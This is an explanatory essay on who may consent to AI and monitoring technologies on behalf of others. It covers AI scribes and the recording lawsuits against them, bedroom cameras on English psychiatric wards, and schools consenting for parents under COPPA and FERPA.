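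This is clearly better than moving the bracelet to Robert's ankle, but it leaves hard questions. He might dislike only the strap, in which case a tag sewn into his jacket would solve the problem. But if he hates being tracked, the tag would only hide what he objects to. Staff would have to find out which it is, and they have an interest in the answer because they save time when he wears the bracelet. He may also refuse it one day and wear it happily the next. A workable rule would be to take the bracelet off whenever he resists and, if he resists on several days, to require a new decision involving someone from outside the home.

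Safety is sometimes a reason not to honor Robert's refusal. If he had twice been found in the snow, his daughter might reasonably want him to keep the bracelet on. But this bracelet couldn't have located him outside the building, so the staff should have given his refusal much more weight.

Continuing assent also depends on the resident noticing the device. Robert could object because he felt something on his wrist. A woman who sleeps under a silent ceiling sensor will probably never object to it, and her calm doesn't show that she accepts it. Before treating her behaviour as assent, staff would have to point to the sensor, explain in simple words that it watches her at night, and see how she reacts. They would need to repeat this every few weeks because she may forget.

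## When may a hospital use AI on a patient without asking?

Most hospital patients can make their own decisions, so a hospital that wants to use AI on them can ask them and rarely needs a proxy. But hospitals also do many things without asking, on the understanding that a patient who comes for treatment accepts the ordinary ways of providing it. It is doubtful whether that understanding covers an app that records a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, and even more doubtful whether it covers a camera that monitors psychiatric patients in their bedrooms.

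### From the consulting room to the record

Suppose the mother in the camera example falls again, and her daughter takes her to a clinic in California. The doctor puts a phone on the desk and opens an AI scribe, which hospitals also call ambient documentation. What the two women say then travels like this:

1. The phone records everyone in the room.
2. It sends the audio to servers outside the clinic.
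3. The vendor's software transcribes the audio and drafts a note.
4. The doctor corrects the draft and adds it to the patient's record.

Doctors mostly want AI scribes because they hate typing notes, though the time saved is small. In a study of five American hospitals summarised by RheumNow, scribes were associated with 16 minutes less documentation a day (10%) and half an extra patient visit a week. Scribes may also benefit patients by letting doctors look at them instead of a screen.

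Patients have started to sue over being recorded and having the recording sent to a company, neither of which happens when a doctor types her own notes.

Jose Saucedo sued the San Diego health system Sharp HealthCare in November 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He alleges that one of its clinics used Abridge, an AI scribe app, to record his July appointment without his consent. He learned about the scribe by reading his medical notes. He wants damages, an amendment to his medical records and a proper consent process. Sharp declined to comment on the pending case.

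In April 2026 several patients filed a similar suit in federal court against two other Californian providers, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, which also used Abridge. Hughes, in *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*, lists the three laws they rely on:

- The California Invasion of Privacy Act requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.
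- California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act restricts who may receive medical information. A valid authorisation has to meet detailed requirements, down to the size of the type.
- The Federal Wiretap Act usually requires only one participant's agreement, so the providers can be expected to reply that the doctor agreed.

The patients argue that the violation happens "at the moment of interception", according to the law firm Alston & Bird. If they are right, a provider can't defend itself by showing that it deleted the audio or that nobody misused it. Complying with HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, would not be a complete defence either, because the other statutes may require more. Courts may also count damages separately for each consultation, which could make a scribe very expensive for a large health system. Abridge is not a defendant, although the complaint depends heavily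 on what the company did with the recordings. In April the case was at an early stage and no court had tested the allegations.

California's rule protects the daughter as well as her mother, because the daughter's voice is on the recording too. The daughter can consent for herself, but it is less clear who can consent for her mother if her mother lacks capacity. In the Harrod case, the California Supreme Court read an agent's power over "health care decisions" narrowly, and agreeing to a recording that saves the doctor typing is not obviously a health care decision.

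Doctors' own organisations have made that harder to argue. Gail Renee Raphael, a patient in Washington state, wanted a copy of the recording of a video appointment that had ended with her doctor withdrawing from her care. Henry reports in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that the American Medical Association and two Washington associations urged the court to treat such recordings like dictation or handwritten notes. In August 2026 the trial judge agreed that the recording served an "administrative purpose", so the clinic could withhold it. The ruling concerns access to a recording, and Raphael's suit did not depend on whether she had consented to it. But if a recording is office administration, an agent's authority over medical care may not cover it. In a case like the mother's, the doctor can avoid the problem by typing notes instead of recording the appointment.

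404 Media's *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits* describes a large American hospital network that records patients' conversations with nurses unless the patients opt out. Some patients probably don't know they are being recorded, so they can't opt out. An opt-out works especially badly in an emergency room, because people arrive confused, in pain or unconscious. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent because waiting could harm her, but that reason doesn't justify recording conversations, since a nurse can write the note by hand.

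### What patients agree to when they know more

Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied an AI scribe at NYU Langone, a New York health system whose policy was to ask each patient aloud at the start of the visit. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians who used it. They also surveyed 103 patients who reported having a visit where such a tool was used, and showed them a brief consent script and a longer one. With the brief script, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to the scribe. When the script explained the AI's features, where the data would be stored and which companies were involved, only 57 (55.3%) agreed, so at least 27 patients who accepted the scribe with the brief script did not accept it with the longer one.

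The study can't support very precise conclusions. The answers about the two scripts appear to be responses to a hypothetical choice, and people may be more cautious in a survey than in front of a doctor they like. Lawrence and colleagues recruited the patients through a commercial research app that paid them $30 each. Everyone spoke English, more than four in five had a college degree, and the average age was 37. The survey therefore reveals little about older patients, and nothing about what relatives would accept on a patient's behalf. (The hospital's review board classed the project as quality improvement, so it didn't count as research on people.)

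The drop is still hard to dismiss, because other answers are consistent with it. Of the 103 patients, 77 were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, but 61 didn't want their data shared with the company that makes it, so at least 35 gave both answers. Some may have objected only to the company keeping or reusing the data, but others probably hadn't realised that the scribe works by sending their words to a company.

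Lawrence and colleagues cite a very different result from Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused across more than 2.5 million uses of a scribe when the clinic put up signs or explained the tool aloud. A low refusal rate after a brief notice is weak evidence that patients agree, because notices rarely mention the facts that put people off and few patients want to start an appointment with an argument. One doctor in the New York study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?"

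### Does a patient consent to every instrument?

Some of the New York clinicians wondered why they had to ask patients at all. One thought the scribe was just a tool. Another found that asking made patients suspicious.

There is a serious argument for using AI without asking. A patient who agrees to a blood test doesn't separately agree to the machine that counts her cells, or to the software inside it. She lacks the time and training to assess each one, so she relies on the hospital to choose equipment that works. If staff asked about every instrument, the few questions that mattered to her would get lost among dozens of others. The legal duty to disclose supports the same conclusion, since most instruments add no risk that a patient would want to weigh.

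According to Lawrence and colleagues, the lawyers Cohen, Ritzman and Cahill want patients to give informed and meaningful consent to AI scribes. They say patients should understand what the recording involves, how the hospital will use their data and that they can opt out. They add that a scribe may be inappropriate for some conversations, such as those about violence by a partner. Some ethicists recommend that hospitals tell patients about AI in their care even where no law requires it, partly because secrecy reduces trust. Martinez-Martin and colleagues, writing about sensors in hospitals, suggest reminding patients from time to time that they are being recorded, even after they have consented.

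The instrument argument works for the blood analyser because the machine does only what the patient came for. An AI scribe also creates a recording that would not otherwise exist and sends it to a company, which may have its own uses for it. One doctor in the study learned from the product team that the transcripts would be stored for up to a year and studied to improve the software.

A scribe can also change what patients say in the consultation. In the survey, 35% of patients said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if a scribe was in use, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illegal activity. A patient who doesn't mention her drinking because of the scribe may get the wrong treatment, since her doctor won't hear about it either. This is perhaps the best reason to ask patients first, because it concerns their medical care as well as their privacy.

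Whether a hospital should ask a patient, tell her or do neither seems to depend on what the tool takes from her and whether anyone checks its output before it affects her. On that basis, some common tools would sort roughly as follows.

| Tool | What it takes from the patient | Who checks it | What the hospital owes her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that forecasts how many beds will be free | Nothing new | Ward managers | Neither consent nor individual notice |
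| Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan | Nothing new | The radiologist | Notice |
| An AI scribe | A recording of her and anyone with her | The doctor who edits the note | Consent |
| Software that sets a drug dose by itself | Control over part of her treatment | Nobody beforehand | Consent |
| A bedroom camera | Her privacy, day and night | Staff, if they respond | Consent |

The scan is the most debatable case. In the survey, only 30% of patients were comfortable with AI helping in diagnosis, compared with 63% for writing routine notes. Many would therefore want more than a notice, and some proposals would give them a right to refuse AI diagnosis. But a notice lets a worried patient ask who reads her scan, and if the radiologist reads every scan, the answer will probably satisfy her.

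Lawrence and colleagues recommend opt-in consent to AI scribes in two steps. The hospital would explain the tool before the visit, perhaps on its website, and the doctor would confirm the patient's decision in the room. They would keep this consent separate from the general treatment consent form and consider letting patients accept a scribe for a check-up but refuse it for a mental health assessment. This seems right, and it takes less appointment time than the doctors fear, since most of the explaining happens beforehand. The hospital should also ask the patient separately whether the vendor may reuse the recording.

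### A camera over a psychiatric bed

A patient who dislikes the scribe can ask the doctor to turn it off, but a psychiatric patient may be unable to leave the ward or turn off the camera in the room where she sleeps.

Oxevision is an infrared camera system for hospital bedrooms, made by LIO, a British company formerly called Oxehealth. It tracks a patient's movement and can alert staff to unusual activity. It can also measure her pulse and breathing from across the room, and while staff take those readings they can see a 15-second image of her, according to *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*. A nurse can check at night that a patient is breathing without opening the door and waking her.

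Such systems have been widespread in England since at least 2018. Oxevision alone has been used in about half of the country's mental health trusts, which run NHS psychiatric hospitals, according to data given to a public inquiry and reported in Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

A trust decides to install cameras long before it admits most of the patients who will sleep under them. The Lampard Inquiry's *Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence Paper* (2026) describes how one London trust began piloting Oxevision in a seclusion suite in a male intensive care unit in June 2021, then decided to install it in its inpatient wards. Seclusion is an extreme measure for patients in acute crisis, whom staff must watch closely with or without a camera. Patients in ordinary bedrooms have very different needs, so a pilot in a seclusion suite is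 a poor guide to whether they need a camera.

Once every bedroom has a camera, staff can easily treat the cameras as part of the building, which is what campaigners mean by "blanket" use. Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial 'Spy Camera' Tech* collected accounts from staff and former patients, some of whom described staff wrongly telling patients that filming was "trust policy". Ellie, a former patient, said she protested and was told she had "no choice". These accounts come from people willing to speak to a critical news outlet, and they can't show how often this happened. But according to *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), by Stop Oxevision, a campaign group led by people who have been psychiatric patients, the Essex trust at the centre of the controversy reviewed its own consent practice in 2025 and offered only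 "limited assurance" about it.

### Miss B

One former patient of that trust, Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust, took her case to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the NHS in England. The ombudsman calls her Miss B and partly upheld her complaint in spring 2026. As Williamson (2026), in *'Creepy' Bedroom Surveillance Tech a 'Clear Legal Risk' for NHS Trusts*, reports, the trust had failed in four ways:

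- It didn't seek her consent to the monitoring.
- It didn't give her enough information about the system.
- It didn't turn the camera off when asked.
- It didn't keep records good enough to explain how the system was used in her care.

The ombudsman found that the camera had worsened her anxiety, vulnerability and fear, and told the trust to pay her £925. The trust apologised and said it was changing its consent policies.

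£925 is a small sum for a hospital trust, but the finding has had larger effects. According to Stop Oxevision, the trust held a rapid review that considered whether to pause the system or keep using it with immediate controls. It then switched to opt-in, so the camera now stays off unless a patient gives informed consent. Read literally, that would rule out monitoring anyone who lacks the capacity to consent, which is stricter than national guidance.

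### What NHS England requires

NHS England, which oversees the health service, set out its rules in 2025. Under NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, staff should work through these steps for each patient:

1. If the patient has capacity, they ask her, and they review the decision with her regularly. They take the same approach with children under 16, after carefully considering whether the child is competent to decide.
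2. If she lacks capacity and the technology is still the most appropriate, effective and proportionate option, they seek consent from someone with parental responsibility, an attorney with a valid and applicable power, or a health and welfare deputy appointed by a court.
3. If no such person exists, they make a best-interests decision with her family, carers or advocate, and record how they reached it.
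4. If she regains capacity, they ask her before continuing.

The people in the second step aren't ranked. The patient's care plan must state how she can withdraw consent, and she must get a copy. Data from the system may be used only for her own care unless she or her lawful proxy agrees to another use or the law provides another basis for it. NHS England also requires purchasing checks and the involvement of former patients, but neither replaces asking the patient. Because each decision is personal, a trust must never apply the technology as a "blanket approach" to everyone on a ward, which could be unlawful.

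These are good rules, and they would have prevented most of what went wrong for Miss B. The third step is their weak point, because the trust has bought the cameras and its own staff lead the decision about whether using one is best for a patient who has nobody with authority to refuse. English law allows this as a power to act without consent, so a trust shouldn't record the decision as consent. An advocate from outside the trust would help, particularly if the trust agreed to leave the camera off whenever the advocate objected.

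It is also less clear than it should be whether a hospital may use the technology on a patient who has capacity and refuses. NHS England tells staff always to ask her. It names two lawful bases for using the technology, consent and the best interests of someone who lacks capacity. Neither covers her, which should rule out using it on her. But the guidance also allows lawful interference with one right to protect another, so a trust could still argue that it was protecting her life.

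CQC's *Brief guide* (2025), written for the care regulator's inspectors, sets a lower standard for patients detained under the Mental Health Act. Providers should follow the principles in the act's code of practice and consider the patient's views, whereas for everyone else CQC expects consent or a best-interests assessment. Detained patients don't necessarily lack capacity, but English law lets doctors give them some psychiatric treatment that they refuse. It's uncertain whether a camera would count as such treatment. Until a court or Parliament settles this, a detained patient who fully understands the camera and refuses it could be treated differently under each document. NHS England's approach is better, because a patient who can't leave has a greater need for a room where she isn't filmed.

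The regulator does rule out covert filming, and it tells trusts not to use the cameras to cut staff.

### Do the cameras protect patients?

LIO's main reply to its critics is that the system saves lives. The company told Novara Media that the system had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 self-harm events on the Essex trust's wards alone. Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, told the inquiry that the system had helped staff respond to 1,774 incidents in which patients might otherwise have come to serious harm.

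Some of those alerts may well have saved lives, but researchers can't work out how many from the totals, which don't include how often a nurse on an ordinary round would have found the patient in time, how many incidents the system missed, or how many false alarms it raised. To learn whether patients are safer, researchers need to compare wards with the cameras to similar wards without them.

CQC's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025) summarises the consultancy SQW's review of 68 documents and 11 interviews. The review found relative reductions of 44% in bedroom self-harm and 48% in bedroom ligature incidents, but most of the evidence on self-harm came from a single study. One trust reported 26% less use of restraint in four intensive care units. Much of the material came from people with a particular view of the technology. Some patients'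 accounts suggested that the technology could increase the risk of self-harm or change the form it takes. The review also found that failing to get consent can cause significant distress.

A separate systematic review, which NHS England requested from the National Institute for Health and Care Research, found that existing evidence did not support using surveillance technology on psychiatric wards to improve safety or quality of care, or to cut costs. The two reviews are compatible, since one promising study can justify running a better one and still be a poor basis for putting cameras in half the country's psychiatric trusts.

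The average effect also matters less here than for a drug with mild side effects, because the harm varies so much between patients. Sophie Alderman, who was 27, died by suicide in an Essex hospital in 2022 while Oxevision was monitoring her. Her mother, Tammy Smith, has told the inquiry that Alderman's illness made her afraid of cameras and of being spied on, and that the monitoring fed her paranoia. Smith says there is no clear record that her daughter understood the camera or consented to it. The same camera might let another patient sleep through the night. Hospitals can't account for this difference when they decide for a whole ward, though they often could by talking briefly with each patient.

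### The Lampard Inquiry

The main forum for the dispute over Oxevision is now Baroness Kate Lampard's public inquiry into more than 2,000 deaths of people under the care of Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023. Asked in October 2025 whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, Cozens replied, "Possibly, yes". The next day the Essex trust admitted that the system was possibly being misused on its own wards and elsewhere, according to NSUN, a network of people with experience of mental illness.

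The inquiry has also heard that staff muted alerts. Nina Ali, a lawyer for families, says this happened before the death of 16-year-old Elise Sebastian in 2021, and that staff left Elise alone for nearly 30 minutes. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* relays evidence that five patients under Oxevision monitoring at the trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. The article notes that this doesn't establish that Oxevision caused any of the deaths. But muted alerts bear on consent, because a patient who accepts a camera gives up privacy in return for a prompt response that she won't get if staff have silenced the alarm.

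In December 2025 lawyers for campaigners and families asked Baroness Lampard to recommend that the trust stop using Oxevision in bedrooms within three months. She wanted more evidence first. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports that she said in October 2026 that she would make early recommendations if she found an urgent risk to patients, and that her findings on monitoring could matter to mental health units across the country. At the hearing on 20 October, Peter Mant, a barrister for more than 70 bereaved families, asked for a suspension throughout England. He argued that staff had relied on remote monitoring instead of visiting patients. As of late October, Lampard had not announced a decision.

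Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) reports that NHS England referred ten trusts to the CQC after a review by the group. The Information Commissioner's Office is investigating the company. The campaigners complain, with some justification, that former patients had to do unpaid work that regulators should have done years earlier.

### Can consent make up for a missing reason?

The Essex trust's switch to opt-in may not solve the problem. Rachel Harger, the solicitor who represents Stop Oxevision, told Novara Media that "consent is not a cure-all". In her view, a patient's agreement means little unless the trust has a clinical reason for the camera and has explained it well to the patient. Without a good, evidence-based reason to film someone in her bedroom all day and night, asking her permission risks becoming a formality.

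Consent can be valid even when a benefit is unproven or absent. Healthy volunteers validly consent to research that offers them no clinical benefit. A psychiatric patient with capacity might reasonably prefer a camera to a nurse opening her door several times a night, even after staff tell her honestly that the evidence for it is thin. If they also assure her that she can refuse without losing anything, and mean it, it would be patronising to treat her agreement as worthless.

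But her agreement doesn't give the trust a good reason to offer the camera. A surgeon who performs a useless operation can't defend it by producing a signed consent form. The trust also has duties that one patient can't waive, such as keeping enough nurses on the ward for everybody. So it has to justify the camera before asking her, and it should keep the camera off if it can't justify it or she doesn't agree.

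Harger's argument is more persuasive on a locked ward than in a general hospital. A detained patient may suspect that refusing will look like a symptom or delay her discharge. If the trust can give her a convincing reason for the camera, she may agree because of it. Otherwise, if she agrees, it is more likely because she wants to please the people who decide when she goes home.

A good enough reason can sometimes justify acting without consent. If a patient is in immediate danger and can't make a decision, staff may have to watch her even if she would have refused. That justifies close observation only while the danger lasts, and since a nurse can sit with her, it may not justify a camera at all.

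For patients who can't decide for themselves, Harger is almost exactly right. A competent adult may accept something that does her no good, but an attorney, deputy or staff member deciding for a patient must act in that patient's best interests. They have no sound basis for accepting a camera on her behalf unless someone can explain how it is likely to help her. The weaker the evidence, the more a trust should confine its cameras to people who can agree for themselves. Blanket use tends to do the reverse, because the patients least able to object are the easiest to film. If a trust can't explain how the camera will help a confused woman in her own room, it should leave the camera off, even if her daughter holds a power of attorney and has signed the form.

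## Can a school consent for its students and their parents?

Schools decide many things for children without asking their parents, such as which textbook to use and who sits where. American schools now also consent on parents' behalf to software that collects children's data, even though the main federal law on the subject doesn't mention schools.

Suppose a teacher wants a class of 25 ten-year-olds to practise fractions with an AI tutor that records their answers. The company that runs the tutor must follow the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998. Before the company collects personal information online from a child under 13, it must tell the child's parents what it collects and get "verifiable parental consent". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces COPPA, wants good evidence that the person agreeing is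 the parent. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) lets a company match a parent's face to photo identification, or ask multiple-choice questions that a twelve-year-old in the household couldn't reasonably answer.

### How schools came to sign for parents

When the FTC wrote its first COPPA rule in 1999, some commenters worried that one or two missing consents could disrupt a lesson. *Brief for Amicus Curiae Federal Trade Commission in Support of Appellees* (2025) quotes the agency's reply that the rule did not stop schools from passing notices and consents between companies and parents, or from acting as the parents' agent. The agency noted that many schools already asked parents at the start of the year for permission to use the internet. So if a school authorised a company to collect children's data, the company could presume that the school had obtained the parents'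 consent.

In 2020 the FTC wrote in a blog post that schools "can consent on behalf of parents", but only if the company uses the data for an educational purpose that the school has authorised and for no other commercial purpose. (The post appears in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc* (2024), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.) This went further than the 1999 version, in which the school passes on the parents' answer. The 2020 post seems to let the school answer for them, even if it never sent a form home.

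The FTC enforced the educational limit in 2023 against Edmodo, an education technology company, which agreed to a $6 million settlement. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the FTC alleged that Edmodo had relied on schools and teachers to consent for parents without giving the required notice of what it did with the data, and had used children's information for advertising. Edmodo had also told schools that they were "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA.

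Under the proposed order, Edmodo could rely on a school's authorisation only with a written agreement. The agreement had to limit use of the data to educational purposes, describe what Edmodo collected and leave the data under the school's direct control. A school representative also had to confirm that they had authority to consent. Edmodo had to destroy any models or algorithms it had built, even partly, from children's data collected without verifiable parental consent, which could be far worse than a fine for a company whose product is an AI model.

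The order applied only to Edmodo, but companies treat FTC settlements as a guide to the law, according to AASA's *A Wild 48 Hours for Federal Student Privacy* (2023). AASA, which represents American school superintendents, welcomed much of the order but objected that its definition of a school left out school districts, which often sign these contracts.

In January 2024 the FTC proposed writing schools' authority to consent for parents into the COPPA rule. It dropped the idea from the final rule of April 2025 because the Department of Education was planning to amend its own rules on student records, and the two might conflict. The FTC said it would keep enforcing COPPA in line with its existing guidance. This has left people unsure what the law is. The trade publication K-12 Dive reported in one article that districts could still consent in place of parents for purely educational uses, and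 in another that education technology companies still had no exemption. Both accounts are defensible because the guidance is still in effect but has never been made a rule.

The 2025 rule is clearer about training AI. A company now needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC stated that disclosing information to train or develop AI is not integral. If the maker of the fractions tutor wants to send the children's answers to another firm for training, it needs this separate consent from each parent. A school probably could not give that consent, because the guidance limits schools to consenting for educational purposes.

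But the tutor's maker might want to train its own model on the answers. That involves no third party, so the separate-consent requirement doesn't apply, and the company could argue that a better tutor serves an educational purpose. The Edmodo order's definition allows this argument because it excludes only commercial purposes "unrelated to the provision of the online service requested by the school".

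### Sharing records without anyone's consent

Schools have another route under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a 1974 law on student records that covers schools receiving federal education money. A school normally needs a parent's written consent to disclose records that identify a child. One exception lets it share them with "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest, and an outside company can count as a school official if:

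1. it does a job that the school would otherwise give to its own staff;
2. the school directly controls how it uses and maintains the records; and
3. it uses the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and follows FERPA's limits on passing them on.

The school must tell parents each year whom it treats as a school official, but it doesn't have to ask them.

Under this route, unlike under the FTC's guidance, nobody pretends that the parents agreed. It relies instead on the school's control, which may be weak. A district can write "direct control" into a contract and still not know what a large software company does with its pupils' work.

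The exception also doesn't satisfy COPPA, which governs what the company collects, while FERPA governs what the school discloses. The school may be free to send a class list to the company that makes the tutor, but the company still needs consent to collect what the children type.

### Three mothers against IXL

IXL Learning sells educational software to schools. Three mothers whose children attend public schools in Kansas sued the company, alleging that it had collected their families' data without consent and made money from it. IXL wanted to send the dispute to private arbitration, as its terms of service required. It had given those terms to the school districts, but there was no evidence that anyone had shown them to the parents. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc.* on three arguments for holding the parents to the terms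 anyway.

IXL first relied on a consent warranty in the terms, in which a school using the software with children under 13 promised that it had authority to consent for their parents. The court held that this promise couldn't make the schools the parents' agents, because it came from the schools and not from the parents. The court cited the Kinder case, which applied the same rule to relatives' signatures in a nursing home. The schools had also promised only that they could consent to data collection, so the promise wouldn't have covered arbitration even if it had bound the parents.

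IXL's second argument was that COPPA itself made the schools the parents' agents. The court found nothing in the statute or the rule to support this. The FTC had said in 1999 that its rule didn't stop schools from acting as agents. As the FTC itself told the court, that is different from making them agents.

Judge Rita Lin had rejected the same argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She pointed out that people have the right to control their agents, but these parents had no say in which companies the districts hired or on what terms. IXL's reading would also have let schools sign away the privacy rights of children under 13, whom COPPA is meant to protect, but not those of high-school students, whom it doesn't cover.

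IXL did better with its third argument. Under California law, someone who voluntarily accepts the benefit of a transaction also accepts its obligations, if she knows about them or ought to. The mothers knew about the terms by the time they sued, and they wrote in their complaint, in the present tense, that they "use IXL platforms". Lin had found no proof that this use was voluntary, because children in Kansas have to go to school and IXL was part of the curriculum.

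The appeals court reversed her on this point. It held that the parents must prove that their continued use was involuntary, and that they hadn't yet done so. The judges reasoned that the law often compels people to make contracts, as when it requires drivers to buy insurance, and that those contracts are still valid. Kansas requires children to attend school but not to use IXL. The case went back to Lin to establish what each parent knew, whether their child kept using the software afterwards, and whether that use was voluntary.

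The insurance comparison is weak because a driver can usually choose between insurers and can decide not to drive. A mother whose daughter does homework on IXL chose neither the company nor its terms. Oddly, under the ruling she isn't bound by terms she has never heard of, but once she learns of them and objects, she may become bound unless she gets her daughter off the software. Her best evidence would probably be the school's written refusal to let her daughter do the work another way.

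The decision sets no precedent and depends on California contract law, so other courts may disagree. Under the decision, a school can't give up parents' right to sue, but parents might give it up themselves by sending a child to class as usual.

### Would asking every parent be unworkable?

The FTC had also filed a brief when the IXL case was before Lin, suggesting that schools can act for parents in COPPA's notice and consent process. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner, supported the brief but had "substantial reservations" about that suggestion, though he withheld a final judgment. Ferguson (2024) explained in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that nothing in COPPA's text limits parents' right to notice and consent while their children are at school. He added that COPPA overrides inconsistent state laws, so a company might need parents' consent even where state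 law lets schools act for them.

A year later, the FTC was more cautious in its brief to the appeals court. It described the 1999 comment as "literally true" because the rule didn't address the topic, and the agency didn't say when, if ever, a company could presume that a school spoke for parents. The practice continues, though little law supports it.

School administrators reply that asking every parent wouldn't work. Their association, AASA, warned the FTC that requiring parents to opt in or out would burden schools and might lead teachers to give up on the software, according to PIPC (2025). PIPC, a student-privacy organisation, shares the concern and adds that parents would have to assess complicated risks for themselves.

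The arithmetic supports them. If each of the 25 families in the fractions class had a 95% chance of returning signed consent, and the families decided independently, the teacher would get all 25 forms only about 28% of the time. She would usually have to drop the tutor or plan a second lesson for one or two children. A school that used ten such products would have to collect 250 forms for that class alone. The companies don't want the work either. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?* that someone would have to check that each signature came from a parent.

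This is a good argument for not asking parents about every product, but it doesn't show that the school's consent counts as the parents' consent. An ethics board can waive consent to low-risk research that would otherwise be impracticable, but it must justify the waiver and can't pretend that anyone agreed. Lawmakers could treat ordinary classroom software the same way. Goldman prefers a statute that would remove the need for individual consent if companies accepted "onerous minimum practices". Otherwise, he expects schools will just send parents more forms.

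A statute of this kind would be better than the current guidance if it banned advertising, unrelated reuse of the data and arbitration clauses that bind families. It should cover only software that a class needs for its lessons, so a school that wanted to track pupils' attention through their webcams would still have to ask for consent.

### Software that reads students' accounts

Schools also use AI that pupils never open. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, hired Gaggle, whose software searches students' accounts and online activity for signs of danger. According to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026), nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025. They argue that the monitoring violates their rights to free speech and to protection from unreasonable searches.

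The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* describes a suit alleging that soon after Gaggle arrived, it flagged the work of many art, photography and journalism students, that many of them were interrogated, and that their original images disappeared from their accounts. The students say the flagged artwork contained no nudity and broke no school policy. In the same article, Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that a different school system, which had treated an incident as a police matter, hadn't used the product as intended. He said its purpose is to find early warning signs so that adults can step in before a problem reaches the police.

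When one father tried to opt his son out, the principal told him she had no authority to allow it, Lindemyer (2026) reported in the Lawrence High School student newspaper. He then wrote to a long list of administrators and board members and waited more than two weeks for an answer, according to Dunn in *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit*. The deputy superintendent and the school board president told him that opting out wasn't possible. The students allege in their suit that the district had earlier told families it would allow opt-outs on request. Administrators had also agreed to exempt student journalists, who needed to protect confidential material, but the students allege that the district never honoured the exemption.

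The district denies breaking the law. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* sets out its main arguments:

- Students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on platforms that the school owns.
- The Children's Internet Protection Act and other duties to protect children permitted the monitoring, and perhaps even required it.
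- Students could have used Microsoft 365, which the district also provided and didn't monitor.

None of these arguments depends on anyone's consent. The last two are also hard to reconcile. If the law required the district to monitor students for their safety, it is hard to see why the district gave them an equivalent platform without monitoring. And if switching platforms was a real way to avoid monitoring, officials could have told the father about it. Law360's *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short* reports that Microsoft has used the privacy argument too, asking a court in Washington state to dismiss a suit over data from its school products partly on the ground that the four students who sued had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

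During the Lawrence case, the district replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar service, without an announcement or a board vote. It then argued that the change should end much of the lawsuit. Judge Kathryn Vratil disagreed in April 2026 and let the constitutional claims against the district continue, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She dismissed the claims of students who had graduated because the district no longer monitors them. A jury trial is scheduled for January 2027. Even if parents had read about Gaggle and consented to it, their consent would not have covered a replacement they knew nothing about.

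A serious reason not to let parents decide about this kind of monitoring is that a child being hurt at home may write about it in a school document, and the parent hurting her has the most to gain by opting her out. But a district that relies on this reason has to show that the software finds children in danger, and how much harmless work it flags. It should also make the decision in public, so that families who can't refuse the system can at least vote against the people who chose it.

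### When a district refuses for everyone

Districts can also refuse on families' behalf. In September 2026 the two largest US districts announced limits on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. A New York mother who wants her ten-year-old to use an AI tutor in class can't opt the child in.

A district needs less authority to refuse AI than to agree to it. When it refuses, no company gets data, nobody loses the right to sue, and families can still use AI at home. Refusal does have drawbacks, mostly for children whose parents can't provide at home what the school has stopped providing. A pupil who relies on AI to simplify difficult text may need an exception. A district that limits students' use of AI can also still use AI on them. For example, a school could ban chatbots and still have software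 search every pupil's account.

A school may sometimes have little choice about using AI. In November 2026, protesters gathered outside Google's Chicago office over a policy that barred schools from using Google Search unless they also turned on AI features, including the chatbot Gemini (Education Week, *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools*, 2026). On 1 December, parents from eight states sued Google in Texas. They claim that the company essentially forces students to use Gemini at school (Mion, *Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems*, 2026). They want a court to order Google to remove Gemini from its education products. If they win, they too will have refused Gemini on behalf of other families, including some who like it.

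### What older students may decide

COPPA stops applying when a child turns 13. FERPA gives its rights to parents until the student turns 18 or enters college, then transfers them to the student.

| Student | A company collects her data online (COPPA) | Her school discloses her records (FERPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | A parent must agree, or the school under FTC guidance | A parent must agree, unless an exception applies |
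| 13 to 17, not in college | COPPA requires nobody's consent | A parent must agree, unless an exception applies |
| 18 or over, or in college | COPPA requires nobody's consent | The student must agree, unless an exception applies |

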